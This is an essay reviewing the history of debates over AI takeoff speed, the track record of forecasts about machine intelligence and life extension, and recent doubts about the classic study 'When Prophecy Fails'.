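Vinge had argued by analogy that computers would test ideas faster than people do, just as people test ideas in their heads far faster than natural selection tests them in the world. Hanson took this to mean that faster processors bring faster progress. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers became much faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth.

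In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hal Finney answered that computers might have been too small a share of the world's brainpower to matter yet, but that they would dominate the total within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then, at current rates of improvement, the doubling time might be about two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. An economy that doubled every two years would grow about a thousandfold in twenty years, so even the slower outcome would be extraordinary.

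More had no doubt that somebody would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. Cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence, he argued, and they had not managed to make anyone much smarter. He also thought a fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, warned that a million times more computing power without better designs would produce only "a lot of very fast insects".

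Yudkowsky took the opposite view. He thought that a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design, could complete the process in a fraction of a second. Hanson's historical examples seemed to him the wrong comparison. Evolution had improved the human brain, but the better brain had not improved evolution. In a seed AI, the thing that did the improving would itself get better. Yudkowsky wrote this as

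y′ = P(y)

which means that the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. He added that he would bet all his possessions against an AI following that equation exactly. In an earlier message, Yudkowsky predicted "breakthroughs and bottlenecks": each gain would either make the next one possible or fail to, so progress would come in sudden jumps with long stops between them.

They also disagreed about what AI progress consists of. Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights were enough to build an AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the main idea of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. But those years are spent learning the kind of accumulated detail that Hanson considered essential.

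Hanson and Yudkowsky both cited the career of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. His program EURISKO used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb. Lenat then concluded that the big ideas had mostly run out and began Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts. Hanson thought AI researchers should take this conclusion seriously. Yudkowsky thought Lenat had succeeded with one large insight and failed with many small ones.

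Vinge eventually gave odds. He considered a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome, followed by no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their software. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* entry lists him among those who thought a soft takeoff would be safer, so he was not simply predicting what he wanted. But he didn't argue for the odds at length, and Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". Hanson complained that Vinge and Drexler both held dramatic opinions about timing that they would not defend in public.

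Yudkowsky summed up the dispute in a parody of the King James Bible. In the parody, each man sees the singularity in terms of his own profession. The mathematician sees a breakdown of models, the economist sees a revolution like earlier ones, and the "cognitive engineer" (Yudkowsky) sees the triumph of intelligence. The parody fits the exchange well. On this question, members' training seems to have influenced them more than any pressure to agree.

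### How a small assumption changes the forecast

Yudkowsky had published a simple argument for explosive growth, which Hanson examined on the list. Suppose that computers as intelligent as people take over the work of designing computers, and double their own speed in two years. The faster machines need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

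after which the speed is infinite. Hanson objected that humanity had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in performance. Doubling the number of chip designers next year would not halve it either. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider the scenario plausible as it stood. Damien Sullivan pointed out that computers already helped engineers to design better computers. He accepted the feedback but asked, "would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential?"

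A small model makes Sullivan's question more precise. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers. Let capability I grow at the rate

dI/dt = k × Iᵖ

where p is the strength of the feedback and k sets the overall pace. The table starts with I = 1 and uses k = 0.1 a year.

| Feedback | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.80 | 4 |
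| p = 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 | 7.39 |
| p = 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | 400 | Infinite |

When p is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p is above 1, each takes less time, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the last entry means something outside the model would have to intervene before year 20. Yudkowsky's four-year calculation corresponds to p = 2.

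Most of the 1998 arguments concern one of these two numbers. Hanson's claim that easy improvements run out suggests a low p. The constraints More described, which were experiments, money and slow organisations, limit k and could reduce it further as the AI moved ahead of everything around it. In the table, the highest curve is only 14 per cent above the lowest after five years, so early evidence settles little.

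### The surge and the wall

Kurzweil and Moravec had already encountered the same sensitivity. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002) contrasted a "surge" of very rapid but continuous change with a "wall", a point beyond which nobody can predict anything. Kurzweil's equations gave a surge. He assumed that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge about computers and determines how fast people gain knowledge, which is the case p = 1.

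In a 1999 email, Moravec objected that separate inventions multiply each other's effects. An algorithm that halves the work and a chip that runs twice as fast together give four times the performance. If every increment of knowledge multiplied computing power like this, knowledge and computing power would both become infinite at a definite date. Moravec and Kurzweil agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge, and that Kurzweil's was too pessimistic. Moravec then found that both quantities would still become infinite if computing power rose only with the square of knowledge (p = 2). In the model above, any p over 1 is enough, although at p = 1.1 it would take a century. Kurzweil attributed the difference between the wall and the surge to "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

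Another reason More distrusted the equations was his experience advising companies that bought powerful software but failed to benefit because they didn't change their procedures or their employees' incentives. He expected the slower parts of society to hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil replied that people who still plough with oxen had not slowed down Intel. That answer works only where the fast industry doesn't need anything from the slow one. A shortage of electricity, for example, would slow down a chip company.

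Despite all this, Kurzweil calculated that their expected dates for the singularity were only about five years apart. Yudkowsky (2002) made a more basic complaint on the SL4 list that June. *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* argued that Kurzweil cared about predicting the singularity and not about influencing it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had defended Kurzweil for helping the public understand it. Yudkowsky's complaint makes more sense if a single program takes off, because its designers can then decide its goals. If the whole economy takes off instead, no single designer has that much control, and informing the public may be one of the more useful things to do.

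Ten years later, the question of takeoff speed was still separate from the other beliefs. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, by then head of the Singularity Institute, opened a debate with Goertzel by listing their shared beliefs that technology could prevent involuntary death, that people could enhance themselves by merging with machines, and that general AI was likely this century. The list left the speed of the transformation open, mentioning only "a slow or hard takeoff".

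### One small team or many firms

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff. The debate was more about whether one small project could transform the world with AI on its own than about whether AI would transform the world.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that improve one another and plans to keep improving them in secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe this. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text to an astonished audience. The team had understood the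 future of computing years before almost anyone else, but it didn't take over any industry, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A better mouse helps an engineer work but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improved its own reasoning would change what it invents with. He called the relevant factor "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement.

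Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far a winner gets ahead. A lead grows when success depends on a few crucial design choices or when earlier wins help with later ones, and it shrinks when firms buy from each other, share standards and learn one another's secrets. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Sandberg had similarly argued in 1998 that an advanced project needs specialists in so many fields that a small group could hardly get ahead in all of them. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list and added several, so they disagreed mainly about how much recursivity would outweigh the others.

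Yudkowsky repeatedly compared a takeoff to a nuclear chain reaction, as *Why AI may not foom* explains. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. If one split causes m further splits on average, then after n rounds the reaction has changed by a factor of

mⁿ

If each round multiplies a quantity by m = 0.99, a thousand rounds reduce it almost to nothing, while with m = 1.01 they increase it about 21,000 times. Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement might have a similar threshold, and that returns were unlikely to diminish by exactly the amount needed for a soft takeoff. A reader quoted in *Hard takeoff* replied that Yudkowsky had little basis for calling one kind of path unlikely, since he had also said no mathematics could predict the path in detail.

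The reader had a good point that a soft takeoff does not require a precise coincidence, since any p between 0 and 1 in the growth model gives smooth, continuing growth. But smooth growth can still be fast. With p = 0.5 and k = 10, capability would reach 36 times its starting level in one year.

Hanson put the chance that a hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute, put the probability of a hard takeoff this century "in double digits" in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011). Even Hanson's figure would justify some precautions if the result could kill everyone. After the debate, Hanson wrote a post about cryonics called "We Agree: Get Froze". Both men recommended freezing the dead, a minority opinion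 almost everywhere, but by Hanson's estimates they differed at least tenfold on the risk that mattered most to Yudkowsky.

### Why an earlier takeoff might be softer

In October 2010 Sandberg and Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, gave a talk that linked the speed of a takeoff to when it happens. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, notes that an AI needs both hardware and software, and asks which will be ready last.

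If programming an AI proves fairly easy, somebody will build one as soon as the biggest available computers can run it. The project will already be using nearly all the hardware it can afford, so it can't run thousands of copies, and at first the takeoff can go only about as fast as computers improve. If the programming proves hard, hardware will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find them, ordinary computers will be able to run many copies or very fast versions at once. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang". He therefore expected an early singularity to be relatively soft and a late one to be sharp, and he found it difficult to argue for one that was both late and smooth.

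Sandberg thought the evidence somewhat supported the harder case. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not risen comparably. Some discoveries have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten. He also thought that a sharp takeoff after decades of disappointment would be the most dangerous kind, and that few people would prepare for it because AI would by then look like a failure.

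### What AI progress has shown by late 2026

The structure of the AI industry supports Hanson's position. Several large companies in the United States and China train models of roughly similar ability, with computing budgets far beyond those of any small team. They hire one another's staff and copy one another's methods, and some release models for anyone to download. No company has turned a lead into control of the field. Capability has risen through a long series of products that people could use and test, and nobody has seen a system go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning.

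Hanson was less accurate about what the machines would be like. Scott Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded brains, and that machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. Today's models also rely little on hand-collected facts like Cyc's. They learn from enormous amounts of data, and the same model can write programs, explain a medical report and prove theorems. Yudkowsky's preference for general methods looks better on this point, but he greatly underestimated the importance of computing power. In 1998 he thought that a project of his own on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build a superhuman AI within five years on a computer as powerful as a brain, and that substantially less power would only double the time.

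The feedback Yudkowsky described has at least begun. AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research, with people directing and checking them. Progress has been very fast, but no system has yet gone from human level to vastly superhuman within months. This is only moderate evidence against a hard takeoff, because his prediction concerned an AI that could keep improving itself without human help. It is also unclear when to say AI has reached human level, because current models surpass experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming but still fail at some tasks most people find easy.

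Sandberg's argument fits the period reasonably well, since companies train their best models near the limit of what they can afford. But training a modern model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained it can run many copies as soon as it is finished. Even an early AI therefore comes with some overhang.

Later researchers tried to define takeoff in measurable terms. Alexander writes that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the gradualist side from Hanson with a 2018 essay. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Neither has happened yet, so the forecast remains open. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from performing 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to performing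 all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would require about 10,000 times more effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms.

A takeoff that is slow by such a test could still come early. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that in a smooth takeoff, weaker AI helps develop stronger AI for years beforehand, which may bring the final stage sooner. The essay recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

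Nobody yet knows how strong the feedback will be once AI can do all of the research, or whether competitors will stay close together. If progress depends mainly on large experiments, a million automated researchers may spend much of their time waiting for the same computers. If better ideas let them learn more from each experiment, progress could keep accelerating on existing hardware. Hanson expected leaks to prevent any one project from getting far ahead, but much of today's leakage happens because researchers publish papers and change jobs, and a company's automated researchers need not do either.

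## How accurate were the forecasts about machine intelligence and life extension?

In a passage that Vinge quotes, I. J. Good, who predicted an intelligence explosion, thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but Good had claimed only slightly better than even odds, so this single miss is weak evidence about his judgement. Later retellings of such forecasts often omit the odds and sometimes change the claim.

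### Moravec's hardware and Vinge's window

Many early dates for human-level AI relied on what *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls "hardware parity", the idea that such AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the capacity of the brain. Hans Moravec made the best-known version of this argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how much computing the retina does, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and arrived at about 10 trillion operations a second. If the trend in computing continued, a supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010. Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, by 2038, though people often retell his argument as a forecast of human-level AI in 2010.

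The hardware arrived early. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, observed that supercomputers had entered the petaflop range, or a thousand trillion operations a second. That is a hundred times Moravec's figure for a brain, and no computer of the time could think like a person. AI becomes possible when

computing power available ≥ computing power required, given what researchers know

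Moravec forecast the growth of available computing power well, but he assumed that building a mind would take only as much as the brain itself uses. People who don't know how to build one efficiently may need far more. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A machine running at the speed Moravec estimated for the brain would have needed more than 60,000 years to perform that many.

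Vernor Vinge also relied on hardware trends, but he left more room for error. The journalist Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for thirty years. Vinge named calendar years to avoid the ambiguity of a relative date. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2010 he kept the same dates and still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe.

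Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, lists Vinge's forecast as wrong. Its page *Vernor Vinge* ends the forecast in 2023, thirty years after the opening sentence of his essay predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". That sentence, read alone, did fail. But Vinge gave a range of years to make it more precise, and that range has four years left.

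### Yudkowsky's moving dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasts changed quickly. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 1996 essay in which he calculated that the singularity would come in 2021. In January 1999, he told the Extropians' list that nanotechnology might arrive at any time or not at all. By the end of that year, he guessed it would arrive "no later than 2010". In September 1999, he said that other AI researchers would succeed by 2020 if he wasn't in charge, and that he would like to finish by 2005.

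Some of these dates were goals. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for AI and called it "not the most likely date", but the probable deadline for developing it before more destructive technologies. He later said he would have a reasonable chance of finishing in 2005 if somebody gave him $100 million a year. He never received that funding, so the forecast was not tested.

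The forecast critics quote most often is from 2001. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reports that Yudkowsky expected his institute's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". In the original passage, he added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. His real guess was 2008 to 2015, which he widened until dates outside the range seemed unlikely.

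Yudkowsky sounded much surer on the mailing list. In January 2001 a member named Jim Fehlinger remarked that the promised year had moved from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 was "so ridiculously far beyond" the expected date that Fehlinger could rely on it. His main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing" on a cluster of ordinary computers.

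He also had a technical reason. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and Yudkowsky thought the brain needed its enormous number of them mainly to make up for this slowness. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power required by three or four orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that brings the date forward by

1.5 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 15 years to 1.5 × log₂(10,000) ≈ 20 years

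The predicted date moved 17 years earlier, from 2025 to 2008, so one argument about neurons could account for the whole change. Nobody has yet built a mind with that little computing power. The institute's passage and the email give nearly the same date, but only the passage presents it as a guess. Both forecasts were wrong, and the email's was worse because it left so little room for error.

| Forecaster | Year | Claim and date | How firmly | Result by December 2026 |
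|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | "More probable than not" | Failed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Supercomputer as powerful as a brain before 2010 | If the trend held | Came true early, by his own measure |
| Moravec | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence common by 2038 | Confident | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Would be surprised otherwise | Open |
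| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity in 2021 | A calculation from simple assumptions | Failed |
| Bostrom | 1997 | Superintelligence by about 2033 | Plausible; in 2008, no more than even odds | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010 | A guess, though he planned around it | Failed |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | Superhuman AI by 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | A guess in the institute's text, near certainty by email | Failed |
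| Kurzweil | 2005 | Computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Confident | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Confident | Open |

### How the AI dates look in December 2026

For most of the 2010s, Vinge and Ray Kurzweil looked far too optimistic. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counted 19 surveys about the arrival of human-level AI, the first from 1972, and the combined forecast in every one was later than 2030. Machine learning researchers in the paper's own 2019 survey gave even odds that it would arrive by 2060. But the median in a 2023 survey was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

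AI has since advanced very fast. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in their field, that AI had helped to find. Models often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But in the same month the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that it had tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Because the models' abilities are still uneven, Vinge's forecast has neither come true nor failed.

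Whether Kurzweil is right about 2029 depends on which of his predictions is being judged. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, quote his prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by then, meaning that judges who exchange messages with it can't tell it from a person. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has also repeatedly claimed that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by the same year. Passing the Turing test is much easier. In five-minute conversations, judges have already mistaken a model for the human more often than not. The test in Kurzweil's 2002 bet with Mitch Kapor, the software entrepreneur who gave money to Foresight, is harder because each judge interviews each candidate for two hours.

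Informed people still disagree about the remaining years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil, debating on Patel's podcast two weeks after the article, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. If Patel is right, the date will fall within Vinge's window and Kurzweil will be off by about a year at most. If full automation comes in 2040, Vinge will have missed by ten years, and Moravec's fifty years will be the most accurate forecast in the table.

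### Medicine arrived late

The forecasts about life extension were much less accurate. In early 1988 Mike Darwin and Steve Harris published *The Future of Medicine* in the magazine *Cryonics*, where they tried to describe medicine as it would be in 2008. Darwin was a cryonicist who had worked in clinical medicine for most of a decade. He admitted that the next twenty years were harder to predict than what medicine could ultimately do, which was what cryonicists usually argued about.

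| Forecast in 1988 | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons use small incisions and cameras far more often | By 2008 | Came true |
| Drugs designed from the structure of viral enzymes | By 2008 | Came true, notably for HIV |
| Many powerful new antibiotics | By 2008 | Mostly failed |
| Vaccine against tooth decay | Mid to late 1990s | Failed |
| Animal tissue in patients "not uncommon" | Mid to late 1990s | Failed; surgeons first gave living patients pig kidneys in 2024 |
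| Truly effective drugs for obesity | Late 1980s | About thirty years late |
| Drugs that restore repair in the ageing brain | Early 2000s | Failed |

Several of these technologies eventually worked, so the authors were better at choosing promising research than at predicting when patients would benefit. They had even allowed for delay. Darwin compared medicine with the space programme, where the public will not tolerate fatal mistakes and engineers must make everything safe the first time. They were also right that costs would keep rising. Health care was 11 per cent of American national output when they wrote and is about 18 per cent now.

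Twenty-four years later, Darwin said he had suspected while writing that almost none of what he predicted would happen in time, but had felt obliged to offer something. He thought his worst forecast was probably the one about reviving the brain after cardiac arrest, his own speciality. In 1999 he and his colleagues announced that dogs had recovered fully after more than 16 minutes without a heartbeat. Thirteen years later the treatment had not reached patients. Trials, regulators and doubts about profit can all delay a treatment that works in the laboratory.

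The 1988 article mocked a 1967 list of possible developments by the year 2000, in which the futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener included true artificial intelligence, regrown limbs and suspended animation lasting centuries. But Kahn and Wiener had labelled these "less likely but important possibilities". If each had a 10 per cent chance, most of them should not have happened.

Most forecasts of much longer lives cannot be judged yet. *The Transhuman Singularity*, an article on longevity, reports that Ron Klatz, the president of an anti-ageing organisation, expected the human lifespan to reach 150 years within 30 years and physical immortality by mid-century. It also cites Kurzweil's view that life expectancy will stop being a useful term for intelligent beings between 2072 and 2099. There is little sign of either change so far. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still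 holds the record for the longest confirmed life.

Cryonics is harder to score because its supporters seldom said when revival would come. Nobody has revived a patient, or any whole mammal, from the temperatures that cryonics organisations use. Researchers have made some progress with single organs. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota reported cooling rat kidneys to a glass-like state without ice, storing them for up to 100 days, and transplanting them into rats that survived. Darwin and Harris had doubted this method. They expected that within about a decade surgeons would keep organs for weeks in the cold, or for months at room temperature. Human donor organs still last only hours, or days on a machine.

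### What the futurists got right

The Extropians and their friends did better with information technology, where a few programmers could build a working version of an idea without medical facilities or spacecraft. Three of their favourite ideas became large industries.

Digital cash was a regular subject on the Extropians' mailing list. Hal Finney wrote about it in the early 1990s, helped test Bitcoin, and in January 2009 received the first Bitcoin payment from its inventor. Bitcoin and its successors showed that people could send money over a network without a bank. They did not free people from taxes and central banks, as some Extropians had hoped they would, and most people still use ordinary money for everyday purchases.

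Drexler gave a chapter of *Engines of Creation* to hypertext, text with links that readers can follow, five years before the World Wide Web opened to the public. He was right about its importance. He also expected it to improve debate, because critics could attach their objections to a claim where every reader would see them. Web links run only from the page that cites to the page it cites, so a reader of a false claim often never sees the rebuttal.

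Robin Hanson's betting markets took longer to arrive. Hanson was writing about bets on scientific questions by 1990, but for years the idea survived mainly in small experiments and play-money games. By the mid-2020s people were trading billions of dollars on commercial prediction markets. Much of that money is bet on sport and elections, while Hanson had wanted to use the markets to settle scientific disputes and choose policies. In all three cases the technology arrived, but the social improvement its promoters expected came only in part or not at all.

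### Larger samples

A few famous examples can't show how good futurists are in general. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the former Singularity Institute), used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They turned each of the 95 into a single year, their best reading of when the forecaster thought human-level AI would probably exist. This makes the forecasts easy to compare but loses information. For example, the midpoint of Vinge's range, about 2018, has passed, but the range has not ended.

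Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that experts contradicted one another and that their forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from older forecasts that had already failed. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. They found no evidence for the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, which counts somewhat against explaining early dates for AI by a wish to benefit personally. Grace (2016) reported an error in the paper, so the finer comparisons need some caution.

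The 15-to-25-year pattern has lasted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the 2023 survey's median of 2047 was 24 years away. If forecasters always say "about twenty years", their forecasts are weak evidence of when AI will come. The pattern doesn't show that AI will always be twenty years off, because people who repeat the same interval for long enough will eventually be right, without getting any better at forecasting.

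Kurzweil's predictions have been graded more thoroughly than any other individual's. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them, or 86 per cent, correct or essentially correct. Independent graders gave him lower marks. Armstrong split the 2009 predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. *Assessing Kurzweil* explains that 18 people offered to help and nine did, each grading the statements in a different random order so that volunteers who stopped early would not all leave the same ones ungraded. Armstrong, quoted in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, described the result as roughly half right and half wrong, which he thought "pretty good" for ten-year predictions.

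He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 graders, who judged an average of 91 statements each, so every statement received about 29 verdicts. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* describes a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Kurzweil did considerably worse this time, and the graders judged more than half of the statements outright false. This is probably because twenty years ahead is harder to predict than ten, though the second set of predictions was also bolder.

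Why would an honest forecaster and an honest grader differ so much? A participant in the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* suggested that vague wording lets a charitable reader count a prediction as basically true and a less charitable one count it as false. The size of the unit matters too. Suppose a prediction has four independent parts, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right. Someone who grades the parts separately will give an average score of 70 per cent. Someone who demands that the whole prediction be right will pass it only

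0.7⁴ ≈ 24 per cent of the time

One reader who applied a strict grading rule to Kurzweil's predictions judged 10 to 20 per cent of them correct, while a more lenient grader found over half correct. The strict rule is better if his larger argument needs all the parts to be correct.

A similar dispute arose in 2022 over futurists in general. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had the research firm Arb grade old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did well and Heinlein did badly. Karnofsky titled his assessment *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. The programmer Dan Luu argued in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* that the grading was too generous. Luu checked predictions by a number of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil and O'Neill, and found that most were wrong. Luu also found that people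 who knew a subject in detail did better than those who extended one big trend to everything.

Luu's explanation fits Moravec, who knew computers well and was right about them, but not Darwin, who thought he had done worst in his own field. Karnofsky could accept most of Luu's grades and still hold his modest conclusion that long-range forecasting isn't hopeless. But three writers are too few to establish that conclusion, and novelists who are still famous for foresight are not a random sample.

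### How memory distorts the list

People who compile such lists usually know how the story ended. Suppose that half of all forecasts fail, and that a critic remembers 80 per cent of the failures but only 20 per cent of the successes. The critic's list will then contain

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 per cent failures

An admirer who favours successes will compile a list that is 80 per cent successes from the same record a critic uses to list failures. People also repeat extreme forecasts more than moderate ones, so both lists will probably make futurists look bolder than they were.

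The record is also distorted because human-level AI doesn't exist yet, so every forecast of its arrival that has come due is wrong. Even if half of all forecasters chose the correct year, completed forecasts would show a failure rate of 100 per cent the day before AI arrived. Good and the young Yudkowsky are among the failures because they named early dates. Their errors don't show that later dates are wrong.

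Collecting forecasts before their outcomes are known avoids some selection bias, because editors can't choose them by outcome. Elon University's *Forward 150 / Back 150* sorts forecasts from 2000 to 2006 by the year they fall due, from radio tags in 2010 to brain downloading after 2046. Its editors still chose which statements to include.

Sceptics' forecasts need grading too, but they are often less specific. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson granted that people might have molecular nanobots and superintelligent AI within a century, but thought this "not quite so likely as commonly supposed". That view may well have been sensible, but it includes neither a date nor a probability, so it can never be counted as a failed prediction.

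## What did these communities do when their forecasts failed?

Many people expect believers to grow more committed and start recruiting when a prediction fails. This idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter of a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. Martin believed that extraterrestrials guided her hand as she wrote. She thought they had warned her of a flood that would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and had promised to send flying saucers for her followers the day before. No saucers came, and early on the 21st she wrote down a new message saying that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the psychologists, members who had been avoiding reporters then began calling the press.

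Festinger used his theory of cognitive dissonance to explain why believers sought converts after a prophecy failed. The theory holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and try to reduce the conflict. Winning converts helps because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. If futurists behave the same way, we would expect the campaigners for space colonies to have recruited harder as the colonies failed to appear.

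### What happened to Dorothy Martin's group

The famous account in *When Prophecy Fails* now looks unreliable. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared it with UFO magazines of the time and with Festinger's papers, some of them newly unsealed. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a physician and leading member, sent editors a letter about the prophecy in August 1954. The psychologists wrote that nobody published it, but a magazine printed it that September, along with a promise of a book of Martin's teachings.

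Martin's group broke up soon after the predicted date passed. In 1955 she told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on channelling messages for decades under another name, and her later followers compiled her teachings in 24 volumes, none of which describes or defends the prediction.

Kelly also charges that the observers helped produce what they reported. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the crucial night he made fun of one of Martin's messages and walked out. When he returned and said his doubts had gone, Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. In January Riecken posed as an "earthly verifier" for the space beings so that he could interview members and see private documents. Another observer faked messages from extraterrestrials.

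Baggio and Amouroux (2026), in *When Criticism Fails*, accept that Kelly may be right about the group but do not accept that the psychologists set out to deceive anyone. They quote several notes in which Riecken avoids giving or interpreting messages. They think he may simply have been tired and bored when he made his joke at about four in the morning. That is a reasonable reading of that night, but their reply does not discuss the "earthly verifier" or the faked messages, which are much harder to explain by fatigue.

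The historian Aaron Gulyas raised a different doubt in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. He thought Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted, but argues that a general belief in UFOs doesn't count as support for Festinger's theory, which was about the specific prophecy. A futurist can likewise quietly drop a date and keep the outlook that produced it. Whether that counts as learning depends on how much the outlook contributed to the mistake.

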